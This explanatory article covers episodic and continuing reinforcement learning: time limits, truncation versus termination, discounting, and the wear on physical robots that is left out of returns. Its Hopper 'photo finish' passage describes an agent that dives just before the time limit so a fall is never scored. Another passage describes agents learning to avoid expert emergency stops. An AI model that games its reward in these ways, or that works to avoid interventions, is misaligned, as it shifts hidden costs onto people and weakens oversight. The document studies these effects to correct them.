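# Episodic and continuing tasks in reinforcement learning, and the costs that fall outside the episode

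## Episodes, resets and continuing tasks

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot or a real warehouse, and after each action it receives a number that scores the result. Training changes the agent's behaviour to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. Researchers mostly train agents in episodes. The agent attempts the task once, the software totals the score and resets everything to the start, and the agent tries again, often many thousands of times. Each total excludes anything that happens after the attempt ends. A robot that reaches its target with a stripped gear can therefore score as well as one that reaches it undamaged, and training will not favour either.

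### Agents, rewards and values

At each discrete time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the environment at that moment, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. In the Hopper, a standard test with a simulated one-legged robot, the state lists the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, the actions set the torques of its motors, and the reward grows with its forward speed. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and the agent learns by changing that policy.

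A robot's motors, gears and battery are part of the environment rather than the agent, because the agent cannot change them at will. It can only send commands and observe the results. Wear on a gear therefore affects what the agent learns only if it shows up in the states or the rewards.

The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it keeps to its policy. Most algorithms estimate values by bootstrapping. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward just received to its current estimate for the new state, then moves its estimate for the old state towards that sum, so it can learn before the episode finishes. When the task itself ends, no more reward can follow, so the algorithm uses zero as the value of future reward. Episode boundaries affect the value estimates through this zero. Using zero is not justified when an episode stops only because time ran out,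 since the task could have continued.

### Three quantities to maximise

The return is the sum of rewards that training tries to make as large as possible, and there is more than one way to define it. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, write out the three usual objectives. The episodic return is a plain sum:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

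Here R₁ is the reward at step 1 and T is the step at which the episode ends, which may vary between attempts. The agent maximises the expected value of G over the possible starting states. The sum excludes rewards and losses after step T.

The discounted return has no last step:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the infinite sum of discounted rewards is finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ). Every reward still counts toward the sum, but distant ones add almost nothing.

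The average reward, or reward rate, divides the total by the number of steps and lets that number grow without limit:

r = lim (h → ∞) of (1/h) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_h]

The symbol E stands for the expected value. This objective suits a continuing task, which is a single unbroken stream of experience. It gives late and early rewards the same weight and leaves out only temporary gains and losses, because a finite sum divided by an ever-growing number of steps approaches zero.

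Suppose that rough handling breaks a robot's gear at step 5,000. The repair incurs a one-time penalty of 1,000 units of reward, and the repaired robot earns 0.1 less at every later step. An episodic return over the first 1,000 steps includes neither loss. A discounted return from the start, with γ = 0.99, multiplies the repair penalty by about 10⁻²². The average reward falls by the full 0.1 because of the lasting loss, but a single repair does not change it. If the gear keeps breaking and needs a repair every 5,000 steps, the average falls by a further 0.2.

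Averaging the discounted return over all the states that a policy visits in the long run, as the criterion in Farrahi and Mahmood does, ranks policies in the same order as their average reward per step, r. Each reward appears at full weight in one return, multiplied by γ in the return that began a step earlier, by γ² in the one before that, and so on. These weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so the average return is r/(1−γ), and γ has no effect on which policy ranks highest. However, learning algorithms improve the discounted value of individual states rather than optimising this average directly, so the choice of γ can still change behaviour a great deal.

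Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give an example of a robot that starts at position 0 in a row numbered 0 to 5. Its goal is position 5, and each move from position x costs x + 1. Walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the costs stop. Pushing against the wall at position 0 costs 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing has a discounted cost of 10 and walking about 11.4, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. Walking becomes optimal only when the discount factor rises above roughly 0.92. Georgiev and colleagues regard discounting as a heuristic, and want the designer to start from physical quantities such as time, energy or money, which they call "truecost".

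### The effective horizon

An episode ends at a definite step, while a discount factor γ sets a gradual boundary. An endless discounted stream of equal rewards has the same total as 1/(1−γ) steps of those rewards undiscounted. This number of steps is the effective horizon, which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but with steadily less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and about the same share of the total weight lies further out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis, defines the horizon more strictly as the number of steps that covers all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, this is 459 steps.

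Discounting can also be interpreted as random termination. If rewards are not discounted but the process stops with probability 1−γ at every step, the chance that it is still running after k steps is γᵏ. The expected sum of rewards therefore equals the discounted return. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls it a mistake to think of the discounted setting as having an infinite horizon. The horizon is finite and random, with a mean of 1/(1−γ).

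The effective horizon in real time depends on the length of a step. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to 2 seconds, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates the discount factor for an industrial process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. The result is about 0.999998, which gives an effective horizon of about 56 years. The common setting of 0.99 would give the same process a horizon of about four days.

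Under this reading, a fixed γ implies that termination is equally likely whatever the agent does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that this may be inaccurate where termination depends on states or actions. One example is a machine that wears out sooner when it is handled roughly. Even if its designer chooses γ to match the machine's expected life, the objective will not reflect that rough handling shortens that life.

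### Two jobs of an episode boundary

In the ordinary Hopper task, as Farrahi and Mahmood describe it, an episode ends when the robot falls, when its torso tilts too far, or when 1,000 steps have passed. The simulator then places the robot upright at the origin with a little random noise. The episode boundary separates later rewards into a new sum, while the reset returns the environment to a starting state. A reset that follows a fall is state-based, and one triggered by a clock is time-based. Farrahi and Mahmood call terminations and resets "independent events", and either can occur without the other.

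Rewards that follow a reset can still count toward the agent's return. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) treat a reset as one more transition, with a penalty, from the state in which the robot fell to the state in which it stands again. When the algorithm bootstraps across that transition, it uses the value of standing upright, where an episodic algorithm would use zero. The agent can therefore weigh the penalty for a reset against the rewards that follow. Wan and colleagues also mention a case in which the agent itself chooses to reset, where a house-cleaning robot trapped by cables might ask a person to return it to its charging dock.

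An episode can also end without a reset of the environment. The next episode then starts where the last one stopped, so the episodes are no longer independent. Of all the combinations, this one is the most open to neglect, because each episode starts with the problems left by the one before, and no episode's return includes the problems it leaves for the next.

Some tasks have neither episodes nor resets. Wan and colleagues list inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management, where nobody can return the market or the customers to an earlier state.

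Resets can also be partial. In their experiments, Farrahi and Mahmood returned only the robot's body to its starting position and left the other objects where they were. Designers therefore choose what a reset restores, and that choice determines which kinds of damage can accumulate.

### Why episodes became the standard

Huang wrote in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that episodic tasks make up the vast majority of both benchmarks and applications. The software reflects this. Gymnasium (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) is the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, which had become the usual interface between algorithms and test environments. Every Gymnasium environment has two basic operations: "step" carries out an action, and "reset" draws a starting state and begins an episode. Gymnasium also applies a time limit by default, and it can run many copies of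 an environment side by side from separately drawn starting states, which speeds up training considerably.

Episodes make trials repeatable and easy to score, because the experimenter can run a policy a hundred times and average the totals. With random starting states, the agent sees more situations than it might reach in one long run. The mathematics is also simpler, because an action can influence only a finite number of rewards. In simulation, a reset takes almost no time or effort, since the computer just overwrites some stored numbers. Resetting a physical robot takes time and often a person's help, and Farrahi and Mahmood point out that the agent can do nothing useful while it waits. Georgiev and colleagues remark that adding a penalty for such "physical jumping" would create a new optimisation problem.

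Resets can also speed up learning. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou (2026) interrupted a learning agent at random moments in a simple grid world and returned it to the start. The resets sped up learning more than they speed up a purely random search, because information about rewards spread faster through the value estimates. Zhou argues that in tasks small enough to store each value in a table, resetting does not alter the final solution, whereas discounting does. This is expected as long as the algorithm does not record the reset itself as a transition, because the resets then change which situations the agent sees but not the value of each situation.

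### An episodic task as one endless process

An agent in training starts a new episode each time one ends, and Huang treats the whole sequence as a single infinite process. In such a process, each episode starts from the same distribution of states, whatever happened in the last one, and the mean episode length is finite under every policy. Huang proves that under these conditions any policy has exactly one steady state, meaning a fixed long-run share of time in each state. Researchers usually have to assume this property when they study continuing tasks.

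The proof also shows that, for any policy, the expected episodic return equals the average reward multiplied by the mean episode length. The two objectives can still rank policies differently, because the mean episode length depends on the policy. In one of Huang's runs with a simulated hopper, that length grew sevenfold during training.

Georgiev and colleagues analyse a related disagreement, between a single trip to a goal and an endless version in which the robot earns a bonus and jumps back to its start each time it arrives. If one route takes 10 steps and costs 10, and another takes 6 steps and costs 12, the 10-step route is better for a single trip. In the endless version with a bonus of 20, the 10-step route nets 1 per step and the 6-step route nets 1.33, so the 6-step route is better. With a bonus of only 5, both routes cost more than the bonus, and a robot that can circle somewhere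 at a cost of 0.1 per step does better by never reaching the goal. Georgiev and colleagues prove that the single-trip and endless versions share an optimal policy only if the bonus lies within certain limits.

Discounting can also be described in terms of resets. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that adding a reset with probability 1−γ from every state to any task gives the discounted setting. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses the same construction in a proof. The resets divide the endless run into cycles with a mean length of 1/(1−γ), and the average reward equals (1−γ) times the discounted value of the start state. So an agent that maximises a discounted return with γ = 0.99 from a fixed start is solving the same problem as an average-reward agent whose environment is reset to that start every 100 steps on average.

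For a physical machine, Huang's condition about starting states is the one that may not hold. A robot whose gears wear down does not start its thousandth episode in the same state as its first. Unless someone repairs it, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies. A technician can restore the condition by replacing the gears between episodes, but the return doesn't include what the technician charges.

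### Three ways in which a cost escapes the return

An externalised cost is a real cost of the agent's behaviour that its return does not contain. It can get out in three ways.

Some damage occurs only after an episode ends. Towers and colleagues describe a racing car that must complete a set number of laps. If the end of the last lap is a termination, meaning that the task itself is over, a car on course to crash just past the finishing line loses no reward for it. If the end is a truncation, meaning that the race could have continued but was cut off for convenience, the algorithm estimates the value of the final state, and the coming crash lowers that estimate. Training then favours a slower, safer finish. A low discount factor has a similar effect to a termination, because training largely ignores damage that takes longer than the effective horizon to appear, as wear on robots usually does.

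Damage can go uncounted because the reset repairs it or the simulator leaves it out. When the Hopper falls, the reset stands it upright again with undamaged joints. Its state doesn't include bearing wear, so even the hundred-thousandth fall does no harm. Extending the score past the reset would not help, because the simulation has no later damage to count. The designer has to add the damage to the simulation or penalize the agent for each reset, which is called a reset cost.

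**The reward omits some costs.** According to Farrahi and Mahmood, the Hopper's reward consists of a constant for each step without a fall, the forward speed, and a deduction for large motor commands. Noise, heat and scratches on the floor would be missing from the score even if it were summed forever in a perfectly detailed simulation. Only changing the reward would include them.

The same cost can be left out of the return for several reasons at once. A gear may fail long after the episode ends, in a machine that the simulator models as indestructible, under a reward that counts only speed. Fixing one of these omissions leaves the others in place. An omission alone does not push the agent towards damage, but training will move the policy that way if the harmful behaviour also earns more reward, as when a harder landing makes for a faster hop.

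## Time limits and the hopper that falls at the finish

Simulated walking tasks usually stop after a fixed number of steps, although nothing about walking requires it. A learning algorithm can treat that stop as the real end of the task or as an interruption, and the choice changes what the agent learns. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues worked out the correct treatment for each case, and the standard software now reflects their distinction. Deadlines were already familiar in dynamic programming and optimal control, two older fields that study similar problems, but Pardo and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked them, even when designing popular benchmarks.

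### A jump that pays only on the last step

Their smallest example, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The episode ends after T steps.

Suppose first that T is a real deadline. The best plan is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last step, which earns 1 and ends the episode before the trap gives any negative reward. Jumping one step sooner earns only 1 − γ, and for γ close to 1, any jump earlier than that loses more than it gains.

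If the task has no end, a jump is worth

1 − γ − γ² − γ³ − … = 1 − γ/(1−γ)

This is zero at γ = 1/2 and negative for any larger γ. At γ = 0.99 it is −98, so the agent should stay in A forever. The deadline doesn't change the states, actions or rewards. If someone trains the agent under the deadline and then lets the process run on, the return used in training includes the reward of 1 but none of the losses that follow.

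### The photo finish

Pardo and colleagues found the same pattern in the Hopper, which they trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Episodes lasted at most 300 steps, and the agent's input included the time remaining. The agent learned to hop forward efficiently and then, just before the limit, to throw itself forward. The leap gained extra distance, and the episode ended before a fall could count against the agent. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish" and point out that the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

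Under a 300-step score, the leap is the right choice. The consequences of the fall depend on what happens at step 301. In the simulator there are none, because the reset undoes the fall. If the run and the score both continued, the agent would lose future reward, since a fallen hopper earns none. With a physical robot and a score that stops at step 300, the fall wouldn't lower that episode's score, but a technician would have to pick the robot up, and the next episode might start with a bent leg. A battery controller scored separately each day has a similar reason to sell all its stored energy by midnight, and a language model with a fixed budget may hurry as the budget runs out.

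Deadlines also change how much risk is worth taking. In the Queue of Cars, another test from Pardo and colleagues, a car sits behind slow traffic, nine slots from its exit, and earns a reward of 1 only if it gets there before time runs out. At each step, waiting in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. With one slot and one step left, overtaking is better. With plenty of time, waiting almost certainly gets the car to the exit without risking a collision. PPO agents that received the remaining time learned to adjust their risk to it. In a collision, such an agent loses only the reward it might still have earned, and the score leaves out any harm to the oncoming driver.

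### An agent without a clock

Agents in the standard benchmarks do not receive the remaining time as an input, so a state looks the same to them whether 900 steps remain or one. This problem is called state aliasing. Such an agent cannot solve the Last Moment problem for any T above 1, because it has to treat every visit to A alike. The best it can do is never jump.

Leaving the remaining time out of the agent's input also distorts the value estimates. After most visits to a state, the algorithm bootstraps from the estimated value of the next state, but when the time limit ends the episode, it uses zero instead. The estimate settles at an average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, so it changes with the agent's behaviour. An agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps reaches the limit there on one step in T, while an agent that always leaves that state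 never does.

Pardo and colleagues showed the effect in a grid with two goals, one in the top right corner with a reward of 50 and one in the bottom left with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of -1 and staying put gives 0. An episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for every action in every cell, and explored by acting at random.

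If the three steps are a real deadline, the agent should walk to the nearest goal when it can arrive in time and otherwise stay where it is. An agent with a separate table for each time step learned to do exactly this. The agent without a clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time.

Its value estimates explain why. A cell next to the larger goal is correctly worth 50 − 1 = 49. In cells further away, one step in three is the last of its episode, so the value v settles at

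v = 2/3 × (−1 + γv′) + 1/3 × (−1)

where v′ is the value of the best neighbouring cell. With γ = 0.99, this gives about 31 at two moves from the larger goal, 20 at three moves and 12 at four. But an agent four moves away cannot reach the goal in three steps, and setting out simply loses it about 3. Bootstrapping has carried the value of the goal to cells from which it is out of reach. Methods that use complete observed returns avoid this leak, although without a clock they still cannot solve the Last Moment problem.

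The same agent also does badly if the three-step limit is only a training convenience. With unlimited time, it should always walk to the larger goal, which is worth about 42 even from six moves away, compared with 19 for an adjacent smaller goal. The agent without a clock went to the nearest goal instead, because the zeros at the time limit had lowered its value estimates for distant rewards.

### Two update targets

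For a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the agent's input, which they call time-awareness. At step t, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the target

y = r, if the episode ends for any reason

y = r + γ v(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and v(s′, T − t − 1) is the estimated value of that state with T − t − 1 steps left. Using zero at the limit is now correct and no longer conflicts with other updates, because the estimate for a state can vary with the number of steps left.

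If the limit only interrupts a continuing task, they leave the clock out and use a different target:

y = r, if the task itself ends

y = r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit

In partial-episode bootstrapping, the simulator still resets the robot, but the algorithm credits the agent with the estimated value of the state in which the episode stopped. In the Last Moment problem, the value of B is −1/(1−γ), so a jump on the last step gets the target 1 − γ/(1−γ), just as in the endless task. When the Hopper dives at the time limit, the episode stops with the robot about to hit the ground. The agent has learned from falls in the middle of other episodes that such states have a low value, so it no longer benefits from diving.

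Under partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent never experiences a transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next. Resets at the time limit carry no penalty and do not affect the targets. Wan and colleagues instead record the reset as a transition with a penalty.

The result depends on the estimate for the final state. If short episodes always begin in the same place, the agent may never visit later states, and its predictions about them will be poor. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past their nominal limit until discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible. If no reward is larger than r_max, stopping k steps after the limit omits at most r_max γᵏ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, 459 extra steps are again enough to cover all but 1% of the largest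 possible return. A hopper that dived at the nominal limit would then hit the ground within the recorded experience, so the algorithm would not have to predict the fall.

### How much the remedies helped

Pardo and colleagues compared PPO agents that received the remaining time as an input with agents that didn't, on 19 continuous-control tasks with 10 random seeds each. The limit was 1,000 steps in every task but one, and the software of the time treated reaching it as the end of the task. Including the remaining time improved both performance and stability. On tasks such as Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and Humanoid, both agents often improved at a similar rate at first, and then the one without the remaining time stopped improving. A better walker falls less often and reaches the limit more often, so the conflict in its value estimates grows as it improves. With γ = 1 the conflict was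 much worse, and training without the remaining time often broke down. In the Hopper task, this sometimes produced an agent that stood still and collected the constant reward for not falling.

The second set of experiments used short training episodes for tasks without a deadline. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper and Walker2d with partial-episode bootstrapping and tested them for up to a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. The paper gives the length of the Hopper training episodes as 200 steps in its introduction but 300 in its account of the comparison. The Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes kept going for at least a million steps. In the comparison, the new method also clearly outperformed ordinary PPO, which they had also trained on 1,000-step episodes. An agent trained on short episodes can therefore learn to keep going for much longer, as long as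 it gets credit for ending each episode in a state from which it can continue.

They also built a task with no terminal state, in which a ball pushes a cube to a target and the target then moves elsewhere. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than ordinary PPO did.

Bootstrapping at the time limit also helped Q-learning with experience replay, where the algorithm learns from a stored buffer of past steps. A timeout in the buffer marks where an older policy ran out of time, which may be irrelevant to the current policy. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, larger buffers made learning much worse until Pardo and colleagues bootstrapped at the limit. After that, buffer size made almost no difference.

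Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, checked the result with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different physics simulator, averaging over 10 seeds. Bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved performance, particularly for the four-legged Ant and for HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more easily. They add that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented, which makes published scores harder to compare.

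Opinions differ on how much the error matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail. In the GitHub discussion *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, a contributor to the PureJaxRL library has the impression that proper handling does not usually change performance much.

The settings may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step and can't observe how much time is left. If the algorithm treats timeouts as terminations, it ignores future rewards at one step in T, which amounts to replacing γ with γ(1 − 1/T). With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to 91, which would be easy to miss. With T = 200 it shrinks to 67. With γ = 0.999 and T = 1,000 it falls from 1,000 steps to 500. The error therefore does the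 most harm when γ is close to 1 or episodes are short.

### Two signals in the software

In older versions of Gym, each call to "step" returned one flag, "done", which was true whenever the environment needed a reset. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers did not know about it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" on 21 July 2022 handled time limits correctly (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network).

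Gym version 0.26 replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium kept them. The developers had considered a cleverer version of "done" that carried the extra information. They rejected it because old code would have continued to run with the mistake inside, and nobody would have had a reason to fix it. For a programmer the correction is a single word, as the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* shows:

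wrong: target = reward + γ × (1 − done) × next value

right: target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × next value

Gymnasium's default time limit always sets the "truncated" flag. If a task has a real deadline, its designer has to build the deadline into the environment and report it as a termination. The agent's input must then include the remaining time. The flags record the designer's decision about whether future rewards count, and the software cannot check that decision.

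Current libraries differ in how they use the flags. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true terminations, as standard practice for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from experience that other policies collected. Stable-Baselines3's *RL Algorithms* documentation states that its off-policy algorithms handle time limits properly, with an option to restore the old behaviour. PPO implementations are less consistent. A user of CleanRL, a library of deliberately simple implementations, pointed out on GitHub that its PPO code merged the two flags into one. A pull request from February 2024 described the problem as unresolved and proposed a correction, which was moved to a separate file after discussion.

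Zehnder (2026) handles the two cases separately in *rl-triton*, a library for fast value calculations, and reports that PufferLib, a library for high-speed training, still offers only one flag and no way to supply a value for the final state. Zehnder also describes a mistake programmers can make when bootstrapping. Training code often stores episodes one after another, so the state stored after a truncation belongs to the next episode. Using that state's value credits a falling hopper with the value of one standing safely at the start of a new episode. The code still runs and produces plausible numbers, so simple tests can miss the error.

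Marking an interruption as a termination can also create an unintended penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes agents that practise while an expert can press an emergency stop. When the code marked each stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid stops even with the fine-tuning reward fixed at zero, and its success rate collapsed. A termination removes all later reward, and that loss outweighed everything else. Marking the stops as truncations removed this penalty and let the designer choose how heavily to penalise a stop.

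### Damage that no reward records

Bootstrapping accounts for the reward that an agent could have earned after the time limit, but not for costs that the reward leaves out. If a gait with soft landings and one with hard landings both bring the Hopper to step 200 with the same joint positions and speeds, the algorithm assigns the same value to both final states, because the simulated joints do not wear.

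Partial-episode bootstrapping also keeps the value at zero after a true termination, such as a fall. The return therefore leaves out the work of standing the robot back up, and under some rewards an agent may even dive to trigger a reset.

On a physical robot, a worn bearing would eventually reduce speed and so lower the reward. But if the state lists only positions and speeds, a new robot and a worn one can look identical to the agent, just as early and late steps do without a clock. A wear sensor could tell them apart, but the lost reward might still come too late to matter. At γ = 0.99 and a million steps in two hours, the effective horizon is less than a second. That is long enough for the million-step hopper to stay upright, because a bad hop leads to a fall almost at once, but wear may take weeks to slow a robot.

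## Wear on robots that learn for hours and weeks

In this invented example, a walking robot can use either of two gaits. The rough gait earns 10 units of reward per 100-step episode and wears out a leg joint in 100 episodes. The smooth gait earns 8 and wears the joint out in 400. A replacement costs 300, and a technician fits it between episodes, so no episode's return includes that cost.

An agent that maximises episodic return picks the rough gait, which yields 10 per episode, over the smooth gait, which yields 8. But if repairs count as negative reward, an agent that maximises average reward picks the smooth gait. Over the life of one joint, the rough gait yields 1,000 minus 300 for the repair across 100 episodes, or 7.00 per episode. The smooth gait yields 3,200 minus 300 across 400 episodes, or 7.25 per episode.

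Either gait can have the higher discounted return when the return continues past the repairs. The table assumes a new joint at the start and the same reward at every step.

| Objective | Rough gait | Smooth gait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic return | 10 | 8 | Rough |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9999 | 825 | 794 | Rough |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99999 | 7,148 | 7,390 | Smooth |
| Average reward per 100 steps | 7.00 | 7.25 | Smooth |

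At γ = 0.9999, the rough gait earns about 200 more than the smooth one and loses about 169 more to repairs. At γ = 0.99999, it earns about 2,000 more and loses about 2,242 more. The smooth gait becomes the better choice when the effective horizon exceeds roughly 16,000 steps, which is longer than the 10,000 steps a joint lasts under the rough gait.

If repairing a joint cost less than about 267, the rough gait would also have the higher average reward, so a broken part does not prove that an agent chose badly. An episodic agent would also pick the smooth gait if each episode's reward included a penalty for the wear in that episode, 3 for the rough gait and 0.75 for the smooth one.

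### A robot that wore out its joystick

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari video games with a real joystick. Three servos (small motors) move the stick and press the fire button, while a camera films the screen. The agent picks one of 18 joystick actions, and the servos carry it out by moving to preset positions. The system costs less than $1,000 to build, and its designers wanted it to run for weeks without a mechanical failure.

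Early versions fell short of that. Screws worked loose until the team added a thread-locking compound. The first design used cheap servos whose plastic gears wore out. A more expensive model with metal gears showed no wear after several weeks of continuous use. A horn, the plastic piece that connects a servo to the part it moves, broke in one robot. Switching to metal horns fixed the problem.

Once the robot had become reliable, the joystick wore out. This surprised the team, because people use the same joystick for long periods without trouble. They traced the problem to the controller inside each servo, which sets the motor's effort according to its distance from the target position. The factory settings made the controller react very strongly to that distance (a high "P gain"), so the arm moved in jerks that probably put too much stress on the joystick.

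Javed and colleagues reduced this reaction and let the effort build up over time instead. The movements became smoother, but if a servo did not reach its target quickly, its current could now rise so high that someone had to restart the servo. So they added a "high-current reflex". Whenever the current exceeds 1,200 milliamps, the software makes the servo's present position its new target and switches off its torque for a millisecond. With both changes, the same joystick lasted for weeks of continuous use without significant wear.

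In the main learning experiment, agents played six games, with four or five runs per game and about five and a half hours per run. The runs took about 145 hours in total and required no human intervention.

The team scored each agent by its average reward over the whole run, but trained it with γ = 0.99 per frame, which gives an effective horizon of 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. Because the horizon was this short and the reward came only from the game, wear that builds up over weeks could hardly have influenced what the agent learned. The agent also had little control over that wear, since it chose only where the joystick should go, and the servo settings determined how forcefully the joystick moved. The repairs that Javed and colleagues describe all changed parts or motor settings, not the reward.

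Besides parts and labour, a repair can require further learning. When Javed and colleagues moved policies trained for six hours to a second robot of the same design, performance fell in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. They let agents continue learning on the second robot in two of the games, and performance recovered. Replacing one gear presumably changes a robot less than replacing its whole body, but the agent may still have to adapt.

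### Worn feet without episodes

In *Physical Atari*, the agent controlled the hardware only indirectly. An agent that controls a walking robot has more influence over wear, because the robot's gait determines how hard its feet hit the ground. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a physical version of the simulated four-legged Ant at a third of its size, with 3D-printed legs and eight motors, and gave it a task without episodes.

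The robot walks back and forth inside a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres. An overhead camera tracks its position, and the reward at each step is the distance it has moved in the current target direction. When the robot crosses the edge of the circle, the target direction changes to point back towards the centre, so nobody has to carry the robot to a starting position. The usual reward for the simulated Ant also includes a bonus for staying upright and a deduction for large actions, but Lupu and colleagues left both out.

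SARSA(λ), a comparatively simple algorithm, chose among eight preset leg movements on the standard robot. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains neural networks and sets the joint positions directly, ran on both the standard robot and a cheaper version with plastic gears. Each of these three combinations had five 80-minute trials, for a total of 15 trials and 20 hours of learning. The robots learned to walk in every trial, usually within about an hour.

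Parts wore out all the same, mostly during earlier development work:

- Repeated impacts wore holes in the feet, and the team covered them with rubbery 3D-printed socks.
- The stress of walking fractured a hip cover, and accumulated stress cracked leg housings. The team strengthened the connections between these parts.
- Plastic gears wore down in the cheaper motors, and excess thread-locking compound had also got inside.
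- A leg broke during one of the 80-minute trials, and the team repaired it within ten minutes. A missing screw may have shifted too much load onto it. The paper attributes this failure to SARSA(λ) in one place and to SAC in another.

Another leg shell broke because someone overloaded it by hand. Vibration from the learning robot also seems to have loosened the contact in a power connector, which caused brief communication failures until the team wired the power directly to the board.

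The cheaper robot's motors were too weak for its weight. Lupu and colleagues estimate that standing on two legs requires 0.54 newton-metres of torque at each knee, but the motor's nominal torque is 0.28. In a stress test with a heavy load, one knee motor reached its 72°C limit and shut down after about half an hour. The standard robot's stronger motors kept running throughout the one-hour test.

Although the task had no episodes, both algorithms still discounted future rewards. SAC used γ = 0.99 with steps of 0.12 seconds, which gives an effective horizon of about 12 seconds. SARSA(λ) used γ = 0.998, for a horizon of no more than about four minutes. Gradual damage to a foot, like a worn bearing in the hopper, would lower the reward too late to have much effect on the discounted total.

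When the robot became tangled in its power and data cables, the experimenter paused the run, freed the robot and put it back inside the circle. Such a pause adds no steps to the agent's experience, so the lost time and the experimenter's work do not lower the average reward.

### Broken motors per hour of training

Neither example includes a failure rate. An older paper, *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), reports motor failures at two sites over 12 months for two low-cost robots, a three-fingered hand and a four-legged walker. One site trained for about 9,000 hours and broke 19 of the 150 motors it had bought. The other trained for about 5,000 hours and broke 10 of 40. Each site broke roughly one motor per 500 hours of training. These counts include failures during the robots' development, and the team describes the finished versions as much more reliable. The most common maintenance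 job was tightening screws, which the team says came loose because of vibration from repeated collisions.

ROBEL also counts how often a joint comes too close to the end of its range or exceeds limits on speed and current. In one task, the hand had to keep an object turning at a steady rate. Two learning agents succeeded, but their policies violated the safety limits significantly. The reward included a deduction for joint speed, but it also added a bonus of up to 60 per step for keeping the object close to its moving target, which may have made the deduction too small to matter.

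### What smoother actions save

Learned policies often send rapidly changing commands to the motors. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning tends to exploit these commands to earn high rewards. In early simulations of the Open Ant, for example, policies moved forward by jittering their feet, which did not work on the real robot.

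The problem appears even in a simple task. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the distance to a target on a line. The ideal action was to move exactly that distance. Instead, the agents learned to push hard in one direction or the other and kept oscillating around the target.

Their remedy, called CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the usual training objective J:

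J − λ_T ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ − λ_S ‖π(s) − π(s̄)‖

Here π(s) is the action the policy takes in state s, s′ is the state at the next step, and s̄ is a copy of s with a little random noise. The first penalty discourages sudden changes in action from one step to the next, and the second discourages different actions in nearly identical states. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the penalties. Both penalties apply directly to the policy and are not part of the reward.

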